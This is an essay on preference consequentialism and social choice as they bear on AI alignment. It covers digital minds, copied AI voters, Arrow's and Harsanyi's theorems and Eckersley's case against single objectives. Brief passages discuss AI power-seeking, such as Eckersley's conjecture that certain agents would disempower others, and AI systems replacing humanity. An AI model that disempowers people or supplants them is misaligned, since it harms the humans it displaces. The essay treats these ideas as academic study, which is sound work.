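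The simplest preference theory adds up satisfied preferences and subtracts frustrated ones. It gives strange results when preferences are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that someone could design a digital mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. On this theory, if each satisfied preference adds one unit of value, a billion such minds would add a billion units for the price of the hardware and electricity, and creating them might do more good than curing a disease.

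A theorist could exclude preferences as silly as this one. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could instead give digital minds desires much like ours for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. The problem also arises within a single life. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) sets out four ways a desire theory could add up a person's satisfied desires. He finds one implausible for several reasons. The other three imply that acquiring a new desire and having it satisfied is good for a person, and he argues that trivially satisfied desires are a problem for all three.

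In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), Peter Singer considered treating the creation of an unsatisfied preference as a debit in a ledger, which satisfying the preference only cancels. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a general version of this idea called antifrustrationism, which holds that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. Since a satisfied preference is better than a frustrated one, having no preference is also better than having a frustrated one. The forum essay *Conditional interests asymmetries and EA priorities* gives a similar rationale, that an interest gives us a reason to satisfy it but no reason to create it.

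The minds that care about stars are then worth nothing, which seems right. The view also explains what is wrong with Parfit's addictive drug, since satisfying each morning's craving only cancels the debit the drug created. But suppose Mia has 1,000 equally strong preferences during her life, of which 990 are satisfied and 10 frustrated. Her life is worth 980 units on the simple theory but −10 on the debit view, which therefore implies that, leaving aside her effects on others, it would have been better if she had never been born. It implies the same about anyone who ever wants something and doesn't get it. Singer recognised this consequence and looked for a way to avoid it.

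The debit view doesn't automatically favour human extinction, because living people want to go on living and many want descendants. But the frustrations of a long future could outweigh those preferences. If extinction would frustrate preferences worth 1,000 units for each of 8 billion living people, the loss is 8 trillion units. If it would also prevent a trillion future lives with 10 units of frustration each, it avoids a loss of 10 trillion. The debit view then favours extinction, even though nearly every future person would have been glad to be alive.

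Another option is to say that we have duties to people who exist, but no duty to create more of them. Jan Narveson's slogan for this was that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Weaker versions give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, but their defenders have to specify how much extra.

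### An argument against giving AI a single objective

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that difficulties like these count against giving AI systems a single objective function, a formula that ranks every outcome, when they make high-stakes decisions about human lives. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest one he presents begins with 1,000 people at a very high level of welfare, say 100, and compares four worlds:

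1. Raise the original 1,000 people to 101 and add a million people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This should not make the world worse, since everyone already there gains and the newcomers have lives worth living.
2. Put everyone at 2. If there are enough people at the bottom, this should be at least as good, because it removes the inequality and doubles the welfare of a million people.
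3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This must be better.
4. Compare the result with the 1,000 people at 100. The original world should be at least as good, since a world of excellent lives is no worse than any number of lives barely worth living.

The first three judgements imply that the last world is better than the original one, which contradicts the fourth, so no ranking is consistent with all four.

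Each theory of value requires giving up one of these principles. Someone who adds up satisfied preferences rejects the fourth and accepts what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. A defender of the debit view rejects the first, because the million newcomers bring frustrated preferences. Eckersley objects that building one answer into a machine would be irresponsible, because there is too little agreement about which principle to give up.

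Having the machine learn its objective from people doesn't solve this. Supervisors who see the four comparisons one at a time may well endorse all of them. Eckersley adds that learning methods that pool existing agents' preferences may amount to a dictatorship of the present.

He recommends building uncertainty into the objective. The system could treat some pairs of worlds as incomparable, but it would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three determine the fourth. Alternatively, it could assign probabilities. Every complete ranking of the worlds violates at least one of the four principles, so the chances of violating them add up to at least 100%, and at least one principle must have a chance of violation of 25% or more. With a cycle of *n* steps, that minimum is 1/*n*.

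A system with this uncertainty could ask for supervision, do nothing, choose at random or look for a clearly better option. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. His theorems show that a system can't satisfy all of our intuitions with certainty, but not that an uncertain system would treat people better than one whose designers had knowingly given up a principle. He conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with open-ended objectives held with certainty would almost always try to disempower others, whereas uncertain agents generally wouldn't.

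### Copied voters

Baum cites a proposal by Hubbard that an AI should have legal standing if it has complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. Baum thinks the bar for moral standing should, if anything, be lower, because moral standing doesn't require the ability to function in court. But Roman Yampolskiy argues that people should keep machines as expendable tools and never build one that deserves standing. Baum replies that we might then forgo some of the most useful systems.

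An AI can qualify for moral standing fairly easily on a preference account. Shulman and Bostrom note that we can ascribe preferences to a system because doing so helps explain its behaviour, without settling whether it is conscious. This test alone would admit some very simple devices, so a preference consequentialist probably needs a further condition. The standing of a great many machines will depend on whether that condition is consciousness.

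Machines that qualify raise a problem that no other group raises in quite the same form, because anyone with the hardware can copy them. Suppose 1,000 human voters are deciding whether to divert a region's electricity from homes to data centres, with 900 against and 100 in favour. Suppose also that there are 2,000 copies of one AI system, all in favour, and that each *lineage*, meaning an original system and all its copies, gets one vote in total, however many copies it includes.

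| Rule | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 2,100 | 900 | Passes |
| One vote per lineage | 101 | 900 | Fails |
| No standing for AI systems | 100 | 900 | Fails |

One vote per mind treats every voter alike, but it lets whoever can pay for enough copies decide the result. Here 801 copies would have been enough. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production of minds.

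Denying the copies standing removes the incentive to make them. But if their preferences matter, it also ignores two-thirds of the population. To Baum, disenfranchising AIs because they would outvote us resembles apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority.

Giving each lineage one share makes the number of copies irrelevant, and is the most attractive of the three rules if the copies think alike. But after ten years of different work and different friends, the copies might disagree, and one vote would no longer represent them. Someone could also cheat in a new way, by building 801 slightly different systems and registering each as a separate lineage.

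Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such rules by imagining that humans had the same abilities. If people could duplicate themselves, we would probably change the constitution so that nobody could win an election by making voting clones, perhaps by requiring anyone who copied herself to share her vote with the copies. If that would be fair to humans, a similar rule may be fair to machines. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that beings with equal moral status need not have equal political power, citing copies produced by illegal mass replication as an example.

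For a preference consequentialist, limiting the copies' votes doesn't settle how much their preferences matter. If the preferences of all 2,000 copies count, frustrating them all is worse than frustrating those of a single system, however the votes are divided. The debit view and the simple theory differ on whether to make contented copies, but under both, what happens to the copies counts in full once they exist.

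### Sharing the world with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a *super-beneficiary*. Digital minds might qualify because they run faster, need fewer resources to maintain or have preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a theory that adds up benefits would usually imply that the digital minds should get the energy. A universal basic income that paid everyone equally could also shrink as the digital population grew, until it was too small to keep a human alive.

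*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the argument conflates individuals with groups. A super-beneficiary is by definition an individual, but one of the reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could become very numerous, which is a fact about the group. The distinction matters for choosing a rule because giving every mind one vote stops an individual with extraordinary needs from dominating, but does not limit a large population with ordinary needs.

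Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the economy many orders of magnitude larger. The proposal is a good hedge for people who are unsure which side is right. A utilitarian with no doubts would still want the last 0.01%, which in such a large economy might satisfy a vast number of preferences. So humans would need some way to make the agreement hold after the digital minds outnumbered them.

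### Can an impartial theory favour human preferences?

Suppose AI systems with aims unlike ours replace humanity and mostly get what they want. A preference utilitarian who gives equal weight to equal preferences can't object to this just because the preferences being satisfied aren't human. Some utilitarians conclude that making AI share human preferences has no clear value in itself, because it changes what future beings want without necessarily giving them more of what they want.

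Their critics have several replies that don't favour humans as such. One is that replacing people alive today would frustrate their preference to survive. A large enough population of satisfied machines could outweigh this loss on the simple theory, but not on the debit view, because there the machines' satisfied preferences add nothing. Another reply is that a system devoted to one goal might fill the world with machinery that has no preferences of its own. Critics also argue that if humans stay in control, they can still decide later to make room for other minds, whereas extinction is permanent. This last argument depends on what people would do with that control, and since most people aren't utilitarians, they might well spend the resources on themselves.

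Someone could instead openly defend favouring humans, as states favour their own citizens over needier foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing many human groups. They add that if we favour someone because she belongs to our community, an AI that has worked beside us for years may have a better claim than a stranger on the other side of the world. This defence also gives up impartiality. An impartial preference utilitarian can oppose replacing humanity, but only for reasons about which beings exist and what they want, and those reasons could change.

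### Changing the electorate

Whoever decides whose preferences count, or can later change who is in that group, can steer the result. In his 2024 paper, Baum imagines that one country builds a powerful AI to follow the values of all living humans, while a rival spends its money on weapons. The rival then kills everyone in the first country, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors. Baum also gives real examples of governments altering populations through births, including forced sterilisation in many countries and Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority. Mass-producing AI systems whose preferences count would change the population much faster than births can.

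Giving every living person an equal vote does not correct for past violence, which has changed who is alive to vote. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do. Without the genocides committed against them, many more Indigenous people would be alive today, and an average of human values would probably give more weight to nonhumans and future generations.

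A rule that gives standing to all living adults provides no objection to killing some of them, because the dead are no longer counted. Baum concludes that the objection has to come from the law or from an ethical theory that doesn't depend on the aggregate. Preference consequentialism is one such theory. It can object that the victims strongly preferred to live, provided it counts the people who exist before the killing rather than those who remain afterwards. Designers could build this into an AI by fixing who counts on a certain date. That would also stop anyone from adding copies later, but it would exclude every child born after that date.

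Designers who want a particular result can list the defensible rules for whose preferences count, work out which one favours that result, and adopt it. For example, a company that expects teenagers to object to its chatbot could count only the preferences of people over 18 and cite the usual arguments about maturity.

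## Is the best world the one that most people prefer?

Majority voting is the most familiar way of combining preferences, and it needs very little information about each person. Suppose 100 people each score three worlds, A, B and C, from 0 to 10 by how strongly they prefer each one.

| Group | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 people | 10 | 6 | 7 | A, C, B |
| 40 people | 0 | 10 | 2 | B, C, A |
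| 9 people | 0 | 9 | 10 | C, B, A |

Each world wins under a different rule. A beats both B and C by 51 votes to 49, so it is the majority winner, or Condorcet winner, which means the option that wins all its head-to-head votes. The Borda count gives a world one point for each world that a voter ranks below it. Under this rule C wins with 109 points, ahead of A with 102 and B with 89, because nobody ranks C last. If we add up the scores instead, B wins with 787, followed by C with 527, and the majority winner, A, has the lowest total, 510.

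The totals are based on the assumption that everyone scores on a common scale, so that one person's 10 represents as strong a preference as another's. If that assumption holds, a preference consequentialist has good reason to think B is the best world, because in moving from A to B, the 51 people lose 4 units each, or 204 in all, while the other 49 gain a total of 481.

The Borda count uses only positions in a ranking, so it doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one world to another. The 40 people who rank C second score it at 2, barely above their worst world. If they had scored it at 9, C would have had the highest total, 807, but its Borda score would still have been 109.

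### The case for majority rule

The case for majority rule is strongest when there are only two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that only majority rule meets four requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. The rule must give a result for every combination of votes. It must treat voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. It must treat the options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too. And extra support must help, so if there is a tie and one person changes sides, the side she joins wins. Giving some people heavier votes fails to treat voters alike, and requiring a two-thirds majority to convict a defendant fails to treat the options alike, though the presumption of innocence may justify favoring acquittal.

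May's theorem concerns rules whose only input is which of two options each person prefers. Here that input is 51 votes for A and 49 for B, and without other information it would be hard to justify choosing B. But the theorem gives us no reason to ignore the scores if we have them.

Condorcet's argument for majority rule treats votes as judgements about a fact. Suppose each juror has the same chance, better than half, of judging correctly whether a defendant is guilty, and the jurors' errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem is that a majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2%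 of the time. Independence matters too, because jurors who all believe the same misleading witness will tend to make the same mistake.

On the preference account, there is a fact about which world is best, but someone who votes for the world she prefers is not judging which world that is. Suppose the 100 people voted instead on which world has the highest total, and all knew the scores. Everyone would vote for B, including the 51 who would rather live in A. So the jury theorem supports majority voting as a way of finding out which world is best, but not as a definition of the best world.

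### Intensity and harm to minorities

Majority rule ignores how much people gain or lose. Suppose that, in a group of 100, 51 people prefer a world in which they take the other 49 people's homes. They would win the vote 51 to 49, even if they gained only slightly from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses an example to show how much information preference rankings leave out. In one case Peter is very rich and Paul is destitute, and in another Paul is rich and Peter is poor. In both cases, Paul favours a proposal to take money from Peter and give it to him, and Peter opposes it. A rule that depends only on the pattern of people's preferences, such as majority rule, has to judge the two transfers alike.

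Defenders of majority rule can reply that people who lose one vote may win the next, and that a rule that weighs how strong preferences are would reward exaggeration. The first reply does little for a permanent minority, and it hardly applies to a choice between whole worlds. The second is more serious, because under majority rule with two options, nobody can gain by voting against her real preference.

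### Majority cycles

With three or more options, there may be no majority winner at all. Suppose three councillors are deciding what to do with a plot of land:

- Ruth's ranking is park, library, pool.
- Omar's ranking is library, pool, park.
- Jin's ranking is pool, park, library.

Ruth and Jin prefer the park to the library, Ruth and Omar prefer the library to the pool, and Omar and Jin prefer the pool to the park. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The council is like the stamp collector who pays to trade her way back to the stamp she started with.

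Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the council first votes between the park and the library, the park wins but then loses to the pool. If it starts with the library and the pool, the final winner is the park, and if it starts with the pool and the park, the final winner is the library. Such cycles have occurred in real elections, though apparently not often in large electorates.

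When majority preferences form a cycle, different voting rules can choose different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Majorities prefer X to Y by 12 to 11, Y to Z by 13 to 10, and Z to X by 15 to 8. The Borda count chooses Z. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, chooses X. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest of the three majorities, chooses Y.

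### Arrow's theorem

Earlier writers had studied voting rules one at a time. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and asked which rules meet them all. The rules he considered take each person's ranking, with ties allowed, and produce a ranking for the group. The standard version has five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people have. With three people and three options, there are 13 possible rankings for each person and 2,197 combinations.
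- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity*, or weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Nondictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other.

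Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Head-to-head majority voting fails social ordering, as the councillors found. The Borda count fails independence. If 8 of the 51 people who favour A move C from second place to last, C's score falls from 109 to 101 and A overtakes it with 102, even though nobody has changed how they rank A against C.

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives a proof that makes the clash fairly easy to see. Independence splits the group's decision into separate decisions about each pair of options, and these have to fit together into a ranking. Suppose Ruth is the only councillor who prefers the park to the library, but the rule ranks the park higher. Suppose also that Ruth ranks the options park, library, pool, while Omar and Jin rank them library, pool, park. All three prefer the library to the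 pool, so by unanimity the group does too. Since the group ranks the park above the library and the library above the pool, it must rank the park above the pool, although only Ruth agrees. By independence, this can't depend on what anyone thinks of the library. So whenever Ruth alone prefers the park to the pool, the group must rank the park higher. Similar steps extend this to every other pair, so the rule has to decide all pairs in the same way.

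That leaves very few rules. If the councillors' rankings have no ties, any disagreement about a pair sets one of them against the other two. The rule only has to specify, for each councillor, whether she wins when she is alone, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities:

- If nobody wins alone, the rule is majority rule, which can produce a cycle.
- If everybody wins alone, the minority always prevails, and the councillors' original rankings produce the same cycle in reverse.
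- If two councillors win alone, the third loses every disagreement. Suppose this is Ruth, and her ranking is park, library, pool, Omar's is library, park, pool, and Jin's is park, pool, library. The group contradicts Ruth by ranking the pool above the library and the library above the park. But everyone prefers the park to the pool, so there is a cycle again.
- If exactly one councillor wins alone, she also wins when someone agrees with her, because the person opposing them is then alone and loses. She is a dictator. Her own ranking is consistent, so there is never a cycle.

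Only the three dictatorships never produce a cycle. D'Antoni shows how to find, for any other rule and any number of people, a set of rankings that produces one. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends the link between the two results to rankings with ties.

### Ways around the theorem

To avoid Arrow's conclusion, we have to give up one of his conditions or use more information than rankings contain. The choice affects which world is best for the 100 people:

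| Way out | What it gives up | Best world |
|---|---|---|
| Assume preferences fit along a line, and use majority rule | Unrestricted domain | A |
| Give everyone a veto | Part of social ordering | Three-way tie |
| Use the Borda count | Independence | C |
| Compare median grades | Rankings as the only input | A |
| Add up comparable scores | Rankings as the only input | B |

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters can't produce a majority cycle if their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. One wants it hot, one warm and one cold, and the majority winner is warm, the favourite of the bear in the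 middle. The 100 people's preferences also fit along a line, with the worlds in the order A, C, B. Their majority ranking is consistent, but it puts B, the world with the highest total, last. So avoiding cycles doesn't solve the problem of intensity. Whole worlds also differ in so many ways that there is little reason to expect people's rankings of them to fit along one line, although there is some evidence that deliberation can bring preferences closer to this pattern.

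Weakening social ordering is less promising. Suppose society's strict preferences must be transitive, but its ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that if we keep Arrow's other conditions, this only adds rules that give each member of some group a veto. Society strictly prefers one option to another if everyone in that group does, and never if anyone in it strictly prefers the other option. If all 100 people have a veto, no world ranks above any other, because in every pair of worlds, each world has some people who strictly prefer it.

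Conitzer and colleagues conclude that any rule based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Independence is also the condition with the weakest defence. Arrow motivated it with the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close, arguing that voters' opinions of the dead candidate shouldn't affect the choice among the survivors. But independence compares cases in which voters' preferences differ, and in Arrow's example they stay the same. The alternatives it excludes may also be relevant. Gerry Mackie points out that in the 2000 American presidential election, independence would exclude voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from a comparison of Al Gore with George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

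A preference consequentialist has a further reason to use this information, because someone who ranks twenty worlds between A and B probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks A and B next to each other. But the result then depends on which options are on the list. If we take B off the list, the Borda count ranks A above C by 51 points to 49, so whoever draws up the list can influence which option wins.

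Another approach is to ask people to grade the options instead of ranking them. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed that methods using grades can meet versions of all five of Arrow's conditions, for example by ordering options by their median grade. If we treat the 100 people's scores as grades, the medians are 10 for A, 7 for C and 6 for B, so A wins. Median grades can still ignore intensity, since A's median would be 10 whether the other 49 people gave it 0 or 9. Grades must also mean the same thing to everyone. If one person's "good" might be another's "terrible", grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

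Adding up scores takes account of how strongly each person prefers one option to another, but the scores must also be comparable between people. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that without such comparisons, measuring the strength of people's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem.

### When people have a reason to lie

So far the 100 people have reported their preferences honestly, but the Borda count gives some of them a reason not to. If between 8 and 12 of A's supporters pretend to rank C last, A wins instead of C. If 14 or more do it, B, the world they like least, wins. Borda reportedly answered this objection by insisting that his scheme was for honest people.

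In the 1970s Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the problem is general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that chooses one winner from people's rankings, works for all possible rankings, and allows at least three options to win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, there will be some situation in which someone can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

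Asking people for scores doesn't help, because they can misreport them. If A's 51 supporters all claim to value B and C at 0, B's total falls from 787 to 481 and C's from 527 to 170, so A wins with 510.

A machine that combines people's stated preferences faces the same problem. If people know roughly how it will use their answers, some may have a reason to misstate them. The machine could then follow its rule exactly and still bring about a world that the rule would have excluded if everyone had been honest. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, raises this possibility for the people whose judgements developers use to train AI systems, since those people may expect to benefit from certain answers. Inferring preferences from people's choices doesn't remove the problem, because people can choose differently when they know they are being observed.

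The theorem doesn't show how often people will misreport. Someone trying to manipulate the result needs to know roughly what everyone else will report, which is difficult in a group of millions. Some rules also give people no reason to misreport if their preferences are restricted to certain kinds. Suppose people each name their favourite room temperature, and the thermostat uses the median. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes a temperature less the further it moves from their favourite in either direction. Someone whose favourite is above the median can't raise the median by naming a higher number, and naming a number below it could only make the room colder.

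### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that unanimity, which seems to be the safest of Arrow's conditions, can conflict with even a very small amount of personal liberty. He began with a common complaint about majority rule, that if you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer them white.

In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd have a copy of a controversial book, and there are three possible worlds: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread.

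Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake, so his preference decides, and society prefers that nobody reads it. Lewd's preference likewise decides between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, so society prefers that Lewd reads it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by unanimity society does too. Society therefore prefers nobody reading it to Prude reading it, Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, which is a cycle.

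Sen's result doesn't rely on independence, so we can't avoid it by switching to the Borda count. Here the Borda count gives 3 points to Prude reading the book, 2 to nobody reading it and 1 to Lewd reading it. The winner is the world in which Prude reads a book he would rather leave unread.

One reply is that what each man reads should not concern the other. Dworkin proposed ignoring external preferences, which here are each man's preferences about what the other reads. Without them, Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it, so both get their way if Lewd alone reads it. They no longer both prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd.

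But external preferences, which Stanford calls "nosy", include not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb. To count that preference and still ignore Prude's and Lewd's, we would first have to decide which matters are private, and people may disagree about that.

We could instead count the nosy preferences and let the two men bargain. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer this to the world in which Lewd reads it. But someone would have to check that Prude was really reading, and that would intrude on the liberty we were trying to protect.

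A preference consequentialist who counts nosy preferences has to accept that it is better for Prude to read the book than for Lewd to read it. The consequentialist can still oppose forcing Prude to read it if giving officials the power to enforce such preferences would leave people with less of what they want in the long run.

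## Can strengths of preference be compared and added up?

When the 100 people scored worlds A, B and C from 0 to 10, B had the highest total. That makes B the best world only if everyone's scores are on a common scale and adding is the right way to combine them. The best-known argument for adding is in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that Arrow's theorem is most naturally about people who know exactly what each alternative involves. Harsanyi brought in risk, and showed that if everyone has consistent preferences between gambles, and the aggregate does too, a weak unanimity condition forces the aggregate to be a sum.

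### Harsanyi's theorem

A *prospect* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.
2. The aggregate's preferences between prospects satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the aggregate.

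If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the people's utility functions and *U* is the aggregate's, it follows that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a constant *c* such that

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*.

The proof has two steps. The aggregate's utility for a prospect can depend only on how much utility the prospect gives each person, because two prospects that give everyone the same utility leave everyone indifferent, and the third premise then makes the aggregate indifferent too. The other step is to show that this dependence is linear. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, do it with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. In between, Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. Give each of them a utility of 0 for a coconut and 1 for a banana, and give the aggregate 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas.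 Now compare two coin flips:

- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
- On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.

Under either flip, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent between the two flips, so the aggregate is too. Its expected utility for the first flip is half its utility for Ann getting an apple and Bob getting a strawberry. For the second, it is half its utility for Ann's apple alone plus half its utility for Bob's strawberry alone. These are equal, so the aggregate's utility for the apple and the strawberry together is the sum of its utilities for each alone.

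The same reasoning determines the size of each part. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, only Ann's outcome varies, so the aggregate must also be indifferent. Set the aggregate's utility at 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas. If a banana for Ann alone has a utility of 0.7, then her apple has 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and a banana for Bob alone has 0.3. If Bob is indifferent between a strawberry and a 50% chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise, his strawberry adds 0.15. The total for the apple and the strawberry is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

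Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) explain in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that Harsanyi avoids Arrow's conclusion by admitting only preferences that fit expected utility theory and by dropping the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Many economists and philosophers have found Harsanyi's theorem striking because it needs no premise about equality, pleasure or the worth of persons.

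### Whose utility gets how much weight?

The three premises didn't require the weights to be 0.7 and 0.3. They could have been equal, or 0.99 and 0.01, or even negative, as Mongin (1994) explains in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. To exclude negative weights, we have to add the premise that the aggregate ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever everyone does. To make every weight positive, we also have to add that it ranks a prospect strictly higher if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

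Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to AI systems that serve several people, and deliberately leaves out those additions. If everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, Pitis wants the system to be free to do the opposite of what the sociopath prefers. But a weight applies to someone's whole utility function, so a system that gave the sociopath a negative weight would work against his harmless preferences, such as what he wants for breakfast, as well as his cruel ones.

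Unequal weights can be removed from the formula by rescaling people's utilities, which is legitimate because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. If Ann's utilities have a weight of 0.7 and Bob's have a weight of 0.3, multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 0.7 and all of Bob's by 0.3 turns the aggregate into a plain sum. So an aggregate that can be written as a plain sum doesn't necessarily treat people equally.

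Amartya Sen also objected that Harsanyi's theorem concerns one group of people with one set of utility functions, so it doesn't rule out Ann's weight dropping from 0.7 to 0.2 if she came to like apples more. Mongin answers this by proving a version of the theorem for a rule that covers every possible set of utility functions. If the rule's ranking of two prospects depends only on the utilities people assign to those two, the weights stay the same whatever anyone comes to want. If we also require that the rule's rankings stay the same when two people swap utility functions, the weights must be equal. But this requirement treats people equally only if their utility functions are already on a common scale.

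Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. Someone judges impartially, he proposed, if she chooses as though she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. Suppose such an observer is choosing for the 100 people. In world A she has a 51% chance of being someone who scores it 10 and a 49% chance of being someone who scores it 0, so her expected score is 5.1. For C it is 5.27 and for B it is 7.87. If she maximises expected utility, she chooses B. (John Rawls later used a similar device, but his choosers go by the worst position they might end up in.)

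The equal chance explains why each person's utility is multiplied by 1/100, but not why a 10 from one of the 51 should count the same as a 10 from one of the other 49. Without a reason to count them the same, the figure of 7.87 means nothing. Preferences between gambles can't provide that reason, as in the case of the two travellers with identical tables, and Harsanyi grants this in the 1955 paper. So if there is a common scale, the equal chance gives everyone equal weight on it, but the observer has to get the scale from somewhere else.

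### Do preferences between gambles measure welfare?

Sen also denied that the theorem has much to do with utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote him calling it "primarily a representation theorem", and add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this without looking into it further.

Suppose three outcomes would give a cautious woman welfare of 0, 25 and 100, and she is indifferent between getting 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for the three outcomes could then be 0, 5 and 10, because her indifference puts the middle outcome halfway between the other two. If everyone is like her and has equal weight, Harsanyi's sum is 10 both when two people have welfare of 25 each and when one has 100 and the other has 0. A utilitarian who adds up welfare gets 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. Sen and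 John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had given no reason to treat von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as a measure of welfare.

Harsanyi replied that if these utilities settle every question of policy, refusing to call them welfare would be a pointless disguise. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks he missed Sen's point but was right anyway. She compares the dispute to asking whether a cube that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until someone specifies whether "twice as big" refers to the cube's side, face or volume. She argues, tentatively, that "well-being" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People agreed about which outcomes were better for someone, and about many rough comparisons of gains, but their use of the word didn't settle exactly how big the differences were. Harsanyi chose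 one way to settle this and showed that a weighted sum follows. On this view, utilitarianism had no earlier precise version that he could have failed to prove.

If Greaves is right, Sen's objection is much weaker, but the theorem also shows less than it seemed to. Someone who measures welfare another way is choosing a different meaning for a word whose meaning is unsettled, and the theorem gives her no reason to add up the quantity she has chosen. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that he and Sen ignored a feature of expected utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed out, but he doesn't think this settles the debate in Harsanyi's favour.

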